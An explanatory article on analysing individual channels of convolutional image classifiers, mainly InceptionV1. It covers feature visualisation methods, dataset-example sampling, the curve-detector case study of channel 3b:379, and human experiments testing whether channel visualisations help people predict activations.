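# Analysing individual channels of convolutional image classifiers

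## Channels, features and circuits in an image classifier

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network is a stack of layers, each containing dozens or hundreds of channels. A channel is the output of a filter, a small pattern-matching operation that the network applies at every position of the image. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the final scores tend to be correct. Because nobody designs the filters, what a given filter matches after training is an open question.

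In single-channel analysis, an analyst picks one channel, finds the images that make it respond, works out how earlier channels produce that response, and traces how later channels use it. The approach borrows from neuroscience, where researchers have long recorded from single brain cells. Most of its early results come from Google's 2014 network InceptionV1.

### From pixels to class scores

CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, explains that a convolutional image classifier is a single function from raw pixels to class scores, however many layers it has. The function is differentiable, so one can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would change any number inside the network. Several methods for studying channels depend on this calculation.

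The basic step is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. To apply it at one position, lay it over a patch of the image, multiply each pixel by the weight that covers it, and add up the products. Take a grey image in which 0 is black and 10 is white, and a filter three pixels wide and three high:

```
patch          filter
1   1   9      -1   0   1
1   2   9      -1   0   1
0   1   8      -1   0   1
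```

The left column contributes −1 − 1 − 0 = −2, the middle column 0, and the right column 9 + 9 + 8 = 26, so the sum is 24. The network then adds a bias, a constant that it learned along with the weights. If the bias is −4, the result is 20. Finally, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the channel's activation at this position is 20.

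On a patch of uniform white, the weights cancel, the bias brings the total to −4, and the ReLU turns that into 0. If the original patch is mirrored, so that the bright side is on the left, the total is −24 − 4 = −28, which also becomes 0. The channel therefore responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right, but gives the same output for a uniform patch and a reversed edge. Because the ReLU removes the difference between those two cases, it can help to look at the values before it is applied. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that one InceptionV1 channel had a mean pre-ReLU value of about −200 across the dataset. After the ReLU, its output was non-zero in 11% of cases.

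Sliding the filter across the whole image gives a grid of activations, the activation map, which records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer runs many filters, so its output is a stack of maps, one per channel. The next layer takes that stack as its input, and each of its filters needs a separate slice of weights for every channel it reads. The general rule is the same sum as before, with more terms:

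activation = max(0, bias + the sum, over all input channels and all positions under the filter, of weight × input)

Filters can combine simple patterns from the previous layer into more complex ones. For example, a second-layer filter with positive weights on a vertical-edge channel at one position and on a horizontal-edge channel at an adjacent position will respond to a corner.

Each layer also widens the receptive field, the region of the image on which an activation depends. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats the receptive field as the key to matching an output deep in a network with the part of the input that produces it. In the hand-worked example, the receptive field is three pixels wide. Applying another three-by-three filter to the resulting map in a second layer widens it to five pixels, and it grows much faster once a network starts to skip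 positions.

### Why a channel counts as one unit

The 784 numbers in a 28 by 28 activation map are all computed with the same weights, each from a different patch of the image. If each number is regarded as the output of a separate neuron, then all 784 neurons detect the same thing in different places, and studying them separately would be redundant. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) note in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers often treat each output channel as a unit for this reason. Many papers on InceptionV1 use "neuron" to mean a whole channel.

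An analyst who ranks images by how strongly they activate a channel has to reduce each activation map to one number, usually its maximum or its mean. Suppose one image produces an activation of 20 at a single position and 0 everywhere else, while a second produces 2 at half of the 784 positions. The first image ranks higher by maximum (20 against 2), but the second ranks higher by mean (1 against about 0.03). Ranking by maximum therefore favours small, distinct objects, while ranking by mean favours textures that fill the frame. The analyst can also crop images to the size of the receptive field, so that the channel gives only one number per crop. Cammarata and colleagues used such crops, but warned that the single number does not show which part of the crop caused the activation. For example, many of the crops that most strongly activated their curve channel showed clocks.

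### InceptionV1 and its notation

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, a homage to the early convolutional network LeNet. GoogLeNet won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, in which a program must sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through three ordinary convolutional layers, then nine "Inception modules". Each module runs four branches side by side and stacks their outputs. Three branches use filters one, three and five positions wide, and the fourth first takes the maximum over each small neighbourhood. In the module mixed3b, for example, the branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, 480 in all.

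The filters one position wide mix channels at a single position. The network also uses them to reduce many channels to a few before applying the larger filters, which take more computation.

The table takes its dimensions from Szegedy and colleagues and its descriptions of the first five layers from *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A Gabor filter (first row) is a small striped pattern that responds to edges at one orientation.

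| Layer | Map size | Channels | Examples of what channels detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | edges, whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | object boundaries, spirals, parting fur, crude small heads |
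| mixed4a–4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 | whole objects, such as cars (in mixed4c) |
| mixed5a–5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 | the last maps before the class scores |

Researchers usually drop the prefix "mixed" and put the channel's number after a colon, so "3b:379" is channel 379 of mixed3b, the curve channel with the mean of −200.

Receptive fields grow quickly down this table. A conv2d0 filter's is 7 pixels wide. By mixed3b, the receptive field is 91 pixels wide along the path through the widest filters, which is large enough for the broad arcs that 3b:379 detects. From mixed4b onwards, it is wider than the image. After mixed5b, the network averages each 7 by 7 map into one number, and a final layer computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of the 1,024 averages.

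The layer outputs add up to 5,808 channels. *Thread: Circuits* (2020), which introduces a series of articles in the online machine-learning journal Distill, gives a figure of around 10,000 unique neurons, which must include more than these outputs. By either count, the network is small enough for a group of people to study unit by unit, as the series planned to do. InceptionV1 has long been uncompetitive as a classifier, but it remains useful for testing new methods because so much is known about its channels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined its early layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied them to mixed4a to mixed4e.

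### From single cells to "Zoom In"

Researchers were explaining visual systems one unit at a time before any of these networks existed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, used microelectrodes to record from single cells in the brains of forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". In these cells, regions where light raised the firing rate lay beside regions where it lowered the rate, much like the positive and negative columns of the filter above. Many responded best to a narrow slit of light at one orientation, and turning the slit by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Other cells, which they called "complex", could respond to a slit at the right orientation over a range of positions.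 The channels of conv2d1 behave similarly.

With an artificial network, one can calculate which stimuli to try instead of guessing, as an experimenter with a cat must. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) treated this as an optimisation problem: among all inputs of a fixed overall magnitude, find the one that activates the chosen unit most. Their method, which they named activation maximisation, started from random pixels. They computed how the activation would change with each pixel, moved the pixels a little in the direction that raised it, rescaled the image and repeated. Instead of convolutional classifiers, they used earlier designs that had learned, largely without labels, from handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. When they ran the search from nine random starting points, most runs ended at roughly the same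 pattern. This surprised them because the problem isn't mathematically guaranteed to have a single peak.

Channel analysis got its present vocabulary from a research programme by a group at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that individual neurons, and even individual weights, are worth serious investigation, as cells were to early microscopists. They made three claims, which they called speculative, and noted that the third of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, made in 1839, was badly wrong.

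Olah and colleagues open by claiming that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature, in the sense that matters most here, is a property of the input that some part of the network tracks, such as a curve at one orientation. A direction is a weighted combination of the channels in one layer. If three channels have activations of 5, 0 and 10 at some position, the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 3 + 0 + 8 = 11 there. A single channel is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Olah and colleagues' essay did the most to promote the study of single channels, but its definition of a feature explicitly covers any direction. They added that the features they found were "often simply individual neurons".

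They next claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously. A circuit is a set of units or directions together with the weights between them. In mixed4c, for instance, one channel detects cars by combining upstream window detectors at the top of its filter with wheel detectors at the bottom. They argued that circuits are worth studying because they are falsifiable, in that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

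The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The authors admitted that their evidence for this was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. The other two claims can be true even if universality is false, but a catalogue of InceptionV1's channels would then reveal little about other networks.

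### Channels with several meanings

A channel is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A channel that responds to dog heads facing left or right is not polysemantic, because both are views of one thing.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has channels by spreading each feature across channels that it shares with others. A layer with n channels can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and interference stays low as long as features that share channels seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why the car feature, which has its own detector in mixed4c, is spread in the next layer across several channels that mainly detect dogs.

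Usage has shifted somewhat since 2020. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any geometric structure in a layer's activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it, so a feature need not be a straight direction. They also require causal evidence before they call a neuron polysemantic. They present superposition as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

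### What an analyst has to decide

The images that most strongly activate 3b:379 contain curves, but clocks contain curves too, so an analyst has to establish which of the two it detects before relying on the answer. Several other channels in mixed3b respond to the same kind of curve at other angles, and it may be more sensible to describe them all together than separately. By contrast, any single description of 4e:55 will be wrong for part of what it does, so the analyst must decide whether and how to split it.

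A single channel may also be the wrong unit to study. In the layer after mixed4c, someone who examines the channels one by one will find dog detectors that also respond to cars, but may never find the car feature itself, which exists there only as a direction across many channels. Barez and colleagues see a reason to regard the channel axes of such layers as meaningful, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. One still has to measure how much better these axes are than other directions.

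## Finding out what makes a channel respond

To find out whether channel 3b:379 detects curves or clocks, an analyst can start with feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates the channel strongly. The analyst can then check the answer this image suggests against dataset examples, which are real photographs chosen by how strongly they activate the channel. If the photographs leave room for doubt, the analyst can use drawn stimuli, such as computer-rendered arcs, and change one property at a time.

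### Generating an image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed Erhan and colleagues' activation maximisation into a method that works well on InceptionV1, and published images for all of its channels. Methods of this kind search for the image x with the highest value of an objective, which usually has this form:

objective(x) = mean activation of the channel − λ × penalty(x)

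The penalty grows as the image becomes less natural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The search, called gradient ascent, is much the same loop that Erhan and colleagues used. It starts from random noise and adjusts every pixel a little in each round:

new x = x + η × gradient

The gradient gives the objective's rate of change with respect to each pixel, and η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 rounds.

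For the vertical-edge filter in the worked example above, the gradient is the filter's own weights: −1 for pixels in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. A step of size 0.1 darkens the left pixels and brightens the right ones by 0.1 each. One left pixel is already black and cannot get darker, so the other five raise the activation from 20 to 20.5. Further steps lead to an edge between pure black and pure white, with an activation of 26. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

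The analyst must also choose between maximising the activation at one position and maximising the mean over the whole map. With one position, only the pixels in its receptive field affect the objective. For 3b:379, the result is a single pattern in a patch at most 91 pixels wide, and the rest of the image stays as it began. With the mean, every position contributes, so the search tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. A single position is better for judging the size and layout of one pattern, while the mean suits channels that detect textures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the mean for most of their images.

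This basic procedure is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same update rule to neurons and channels. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) describes running the procedure filter by filter on a small network that sorts images by how many bacterial colonies they contain.

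### Keeping the noise out

Without a penalty or other restriction, gradient ascent mostly produces fine-grained noise that the channel still responds to strongly. If the search runs long enough, the image also shows some of what the channel detects in photographs, but noise still dominates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the results to optical illusions and linked them to adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to fool a classifier.

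They did not fully understand the source of the noise, but part of the cause seems to be that networks skip positions when they apply filters. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between them fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be stronger on alternate pixels, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the image.

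Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image after each step, reduces noise but also suppresses real edges. The 2017 method relied mainly on two other ways to reduce noise.

One technique was to transform the image at random before each step. The program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment lose their effect when the image moves, but a curve still activates the channel after a shift of a few pixels.

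The other remedy was to change the numbers that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore let the search adjust waves instead of pixels, and scaled them so that a step of a given size changes a broad wave more than a fine one:

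image = inverse Fourier transform of (w × z)

Here z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, and w is larger for broader waves. They made a similar correction for colour, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Neither correction rules out any image, so the best possible image stays the same, but the search takes a different route and may stop at a different image. They could not tell whether the new route was only faster or also steered the search towards more natural images. The corrections seemed to reduce the noise even with every other remedy switched off.

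A clean image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a channel. To counter this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards them for differing. For each image, they computed a table G that records which channels in a layer tend to be active at the same positions:

G[i, j] = the sum, over all positions, of activation of channel i × activation of channel j

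The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. Two images with the same mixture of textures have similar tables, so they score badly even if the textures are in different places.

A single visualisation of channel 4a:143 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the diversity term can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

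### Methods for deeper networks

The 2017 remedies stop working on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that adding more random transformations did not help. They used a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, to generate ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the fine waves in these images had much more energy than those in photographs. They did not observe this with VGG, an older network.

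Their method, MACO, removes the search's freedom to add that energy. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

image = inverse Fourier transform of (r × e^(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. Fixing the magnitudes draws on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Because the fine waves cannot grow stronger, MACO needs no penalty and only two random transformations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the gradients from all the steps to find which parts of the image mattered, and makes the rest transparent.

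Fel and colleagues tested the images by showing them to other classifiers. For pictures of ResNetV2's classes, VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of MACO's images but only 20% of those made with the 2017 method. In a human test, people also predicted a network's responses better with MACO's images. But both tests used output units, which stand for whole classes, so they provide little evidence about channels in the middle of a network.

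In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested inner neurons. They generated images for 90 neurons of ResNet50 and compared the activations with those from each neuron's 50 strongest ImageNet photographs. A score of 0.5 means that a generated image is as likely as not to activate the neuron more strongly than one of those photographs. The 2017 method scored 0.31 and MACO 0.26, so images designed to maximise the activation usually activated the neuron less strongly than the best photographs did.

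VITAL, their own method, scored 0.56. It adjusts an image until the activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for the image patches that activate the neuron most. Repeated patterns make the match worse because they produce more high activations than real patches do. VITAL also weights upstream activations by their relevance to the neuron, which is meant to exclude features that only tend to appear nearby, such as the grass around an animal's ear. A drawback is that the image is no longer independent of the dataset examples. If most of the reference patches for a curve channel came from clocks, the relevance weights would have to remove everything about clocks except the curve. Görgün and colleagues also report that people had low confidence in some of the images for ResNet50's inner neurons.

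Several recent methods get realistic images from a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that activation maximisation had made limited progress in recent years, partly because the images were hard to interpret. Their method, DEXTER, adjusts a text prompt instead of pixels until the diffusion model's images activate the chosen neurons. This works best for things that have names. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that prompts give too little control over the image for many inner features. A curve at a particular angle and radius is a plausible example.

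Zhou and colleagues also object to looking for a single best image, which may be very unlike the images that normally activate a unit. They prefer to draw samples from the natural images, reweighted by activation:

probability of x ∝ natural probability of x × e^(β × activation of x)

If β is 0.5, an image with an activation of 10 is about 20 times as likely as an equally common image with an activation of 4. Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this by computing the gradient of the activation at each step of the diffusion model and nudging the image in the direction that raises the activation. They compared it with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a 2025 vision model, matching the activations as closely as they could. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. The features were directions learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, not single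 channels, but the method can also be applied to a channel because it needs only a number with a gradient.

The newest of these methods does not need a separate search for each image. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to arrange compressed descriptions of images around two centres, one for high activation of a chosen target and one for low. To make a picture, they move a photograph's description towards the high centre and render the result with a diffusion model. They applied this to regions of the human brain as well as to units in an artificial network.

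A more realistic image isn't necessarily better evidence of what a channel responds to. With a diffusion model, it is hard to tell which details come from the channel and which from the generator. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that even MACO's mild constraint could hide a response to something unnatural. When they removed MACO's transparency mask and its two transformations, the target class's score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 and the images became less natural. For an early channel such as 3b:379, the 2017 method already gives clear images and adds less from outside the network.

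### Photographs from the whole range

A visualisation shows what can activate a channel, but not how often that happens in practice. To find out, the analyst runs the network on a large set of photographs and records the channel's activation for each. Looking at only the few photographs with the strongest activations is quick, but they may be unrepresentative. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a way of describing neurons automatically. Its descriptions usually fitted images sampled from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things.

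Part of the reason is that some subjects are rare. If a dataset of 50,000 photographs has 50 pictures of lighthouses, a perfect lighthouse detector can fill its top 0.1% with lighthouses, but at least 90% of its top 1% must show something else. Descriptions of colours, which are common, remained more accurate further down the range. A change in the images down the range therefore does not prove that a channel has a second function.

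Weaker activations can still matter. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case in which the examples that most strongly activated an output unit did not show a known bias, but those with mid-range activations did. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports an experiment that removed different ranges of activation from a network's last feature layer. Removing lower ranges changed the predictions about as much as removing the highest. But the lowest range looked unspecialised, with labels such as "Sky OR Blue" that were much the same for most neurons.

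Dividing a channel's whole activation range into bins and sampling images at random from each is better than keeping every image above a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues point out that when strong activations are rare, most of the images kept lie only just above the cut-off, and a small change to it can change much of the set. Without the bins, a random sample for channel 3b:379 would consist mostly of images for which its activation is zero.

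### Is 3b:379 a curve detector?

The OpenAI researchers who studied curve detectors in 2020 used all of these methods on 3b:379. They had expected to spend a week on InceptionV1's curve channels and spent months, although they thought that the basic function was clear at first glance. Much of the extra work went into separating claims that the phrase "curve detector" runs together:

| Claim | Meaning for 3b:379 | Main tests |
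|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves activate it, not something that often accompanies curves | Feature visualisation; tracing activations back to parts of a photograph |
| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn stimuli |
| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Photographs from the whole range; visualisation with a diversity term |

They also claimed that the curve channels jointly cover all orientations, which is a claim about the family and not about 3b:379 alone.

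Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. This is good evidence that curves cause the channel to respond, because the search adds only what raises the activation. The search also uses no photographs, so an abundance of clocks among the photographs that activate the channel most would not explain the curves. The images also contained unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggested that these lines might correspond to the marks on a clock or the spokes of a wheel, or might just be a side effect of how the network computes curves, but they did not favour any of these explanations.

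To test what in a photograph causes 3b:379 to respond, the researchers multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights that connect them to 3b:379 and made an image of the result. The image showed that the curves in the photographs caused the response.

To check whether the channel responded only to curves, the researchers sampled photographs across its range of activations, including values before the ReLU. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weak positive ones came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated. Most images with activations near zero had straight lines or no arcs at all. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the orientation that activates the channel most strongly.

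This pattern is easy to imagine once one expects it, so one of the researchers labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He took a fixed number at random from each bin of 100 units of activation and sorted them into four groups:

- **Curve:** an arc at about the right orientation that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar arc with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
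- **Opposing curve:** an arc more than 45 degrees off.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, but some images the labeller had marked "unrelated" still activated the channel. When the researchers traced those responses back, they found faint curves in many of the images. The labeller had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages and could not tell real curves from illusions. The correction is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the original labels because the researchers already knew that the channel had responded.

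### Why frequency gives the wrong impression

Strong activations of 3b:379 are too rare to see on a chart of how often each activation level occurs. Above zero, the frequency falls roughly exponentially as activation increases. The channel also appears to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images that count as curves, which seems to undermine the idea that it detects curves.

Labelling errors could produce much of this effect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 crops, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 40, and 10 contain clear curves and give 600. If the labeller mistakes 2% of the 890 for curves, about 18 crops will be wrongly labelled as curves, compared with 10 that really contain them. The channel would then seem to miss most curves even if it missed none. For this reason, the researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the fraction of a detector's responses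 that are correct against the fraction of its targets that it finds.

Instead, they measured each level's contribution to expected value. The expected value is the channel's mean activation over the dataset, and each level contributes its size times its probability:

contribution to expected value of level a = a × P(a)

In the example, the mean is 10. The 100 weak activations contribute 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the ten strong ones contribute 0.01 × 600 = 6, so 1% of the crops account for 60% of the expected value. The researchers preferred this measure because it approximates how much each level influences the rest of the network. A downstream channel multiplies the activation by a weight, so an activation of 600 has fifteen times the effect of one of 40, and a zero has none. They thought strong activations might matter even more than this, because some layers pass on only the highest value in each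 neighbourhood.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of 3b:379's expected value. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the channel. The result is consistent with a curve detector, but 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the case that the channel responds only to curves also depends on the visualisations and the traced responses. Olah and colleagues concluded more cautiously that any other stimulus for the curve detectors must be rare or produce weaker activations.

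### Drawing the stimuli

Photographs are a poor test of generality because they rarely contain clear curves, and the angle and radius of those curves aren't measured. The researchers therefore drew their own curves, varied the orientation and curvature in small steps, and recorded the activation for each combination. Some of these drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its mean over the dataset. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualisation. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference.

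The channel responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations. The researchers explained that a tighter curve contains more orientations. The extremes are a straight line, which has no curve, and a full circle, which contains every orientation. Straight edges at a suitable angle also activated the channel partially, as one might expect if it responds to them as very flat curves.

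That raised the possibility that 3b:379 responds to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers could not draw every shape, so they tested angles. An angle activated the channel when either arm lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle was closest to that curve. When they rounded the corner into an arc in stages, the strongest response rose at each stage, so roundness matters as well as orientation.

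In some of the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors fragile, and found similar behaviour as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1. They had varied only orientation and curvature, and suspected that changing pixels freely could produce much worse cases. The claim of generality therefore holds for broad changes in size, colour and texture, but not for every small change to an image.

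Drawn stimuli also become harder to make in later layers, where the things to draw are more complex. To test a dog-head detector, for example, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles. Sometimes it is also unclear what to draw. When tested with drawn curves, 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers thought it was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They considered this choice partly subjective because mixed4a is the layer where object detectors begin to replace detectors for abstract shapes.

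## Testing whether pictures of a channel predict its behaviour

The researchers who studied 3b:379 interpreted its pictures themselves. An experimenter can test whether such pictures give people a correct idea of a channel by showing them to someone and asking that person to predict the channel's response to a new image. Experiments of this kind have shown that the pictures improve people's predictions. Real photographs usually help at least as much as feature visualisations, but predictions get much worse when the channel's responses to the new images are less extreme.

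### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The participant sees images that strongly activate a channel on one side of the screen and images that activate it least on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel more, so guessing scores 50% on average. For 3b:379, the strong images would show arcs at one orientation, and the participant would look for a similar arc in the new photographs.

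The channels came from InceptionV1, and the experimenters measured each channel's response by the mean of its activation map. In the first experiment, ten people took the test with nine strong and nine weak reference images per channel. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made with the 2017 method. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they guessed in 16% of trials with photographs and 36% of trials with synthetic images.

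Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to outperform the visualisations. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defended the comparison on the grounds that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it means that a visualisation gets no credit in this test for revealing a response to something that photographs rarely contain.

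In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, with scores of 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. These fell to 73% and 64% when participants saw just one strong image and no weak ones. People who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who hadn't. In the first experiment, accuracy was about the same for randomly chosen channels as for channels picked for their clear visualisations, which is some evidence that published examples are not unusually easy to understand.

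The experimenters designed the test to get the best performance possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. A correct choice also doesn't show that the participant understands what the channel detects. Suppose the strong photographs for 3b:379 all contain clocks, and so does one of the new photographs. A participant who believes the channel detects clocks and one who believes it detects curves will both choose correctly.

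### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test of cause and effect in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the photograph shows a clock, knowing that the channel detects an arc at a certain orientation is more useful than knowing only that it responds to clocks, because the participant can look for the copy in which that part of the rim is visible.

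Visualisations ought to do well here, because their supposed advantage over photographs is that they isolate the cause of a response. The experiment had more than 12,000 trials, with 323 crowd workers and two of the authors as participants. Each crowd worker saw one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic images, or nine photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

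Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. The two authors scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' low scores.

Participants could beat chance without reference images because some parts of a photograph affect most channels more than other parts do. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would score about 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area. Participants with reference images of any kind therefore scored only about four points higher than a simple rule would.

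The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the reference images. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what activates the channel, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. But these difficulties affected every group, so they do not explain why synthetic images did no better than photographs.

Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test to evaluate MACO, their method of generating visualisations with natural wave strengths. Their 174 participants predicted the responses of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants made significantly better predictions with MACO's images than with images made by the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no images. All the units tested were in the output layer. A participant predicting the response of a unit that stands for white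 sharks may only need to recognise a shark in the visualisation and then choose the copy in which the shark is easier to see. The result therefore doesn't show that MACO would help with a hidden channel such as 3b:379, which corresponds to no class.

Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, included hidden neurons in a study with 58 participants. In one task, participants judged how well a visualisation matched photographs that strongly activate the same neuron. VITAL's images did best, but VITAL constructs its images to match patches of such photographs, so the task measured something close to what the method already optimises. A good match is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction about a new image.

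### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph test to find out whether progress in computer vision had made individual units easier to understand. This was plausible because a larger network has more units, so it may be less likely to store several features in the same ones.

The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks. The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

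With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the differences between networks were small. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1. ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers did slightly worse. Neither more training data nor a larger network helped. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network tested with both. Even within one network, individual units differed much more than the networks did from one another.

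The experimenters then made the test harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, first the 99th percentile, then the 95th and 85th. At the first step, accuracy dropped steeply with photographs as references and fell close to 50% with synthetic references. Units that had been easy to predict in the original test did not necessarily remain so. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

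ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so about 12,800 of them activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. If the unit detects something rare, such as lighthouses, a new photograph at that percentile may not show it, and even a participant who understood the unit perfectly might have to guess.

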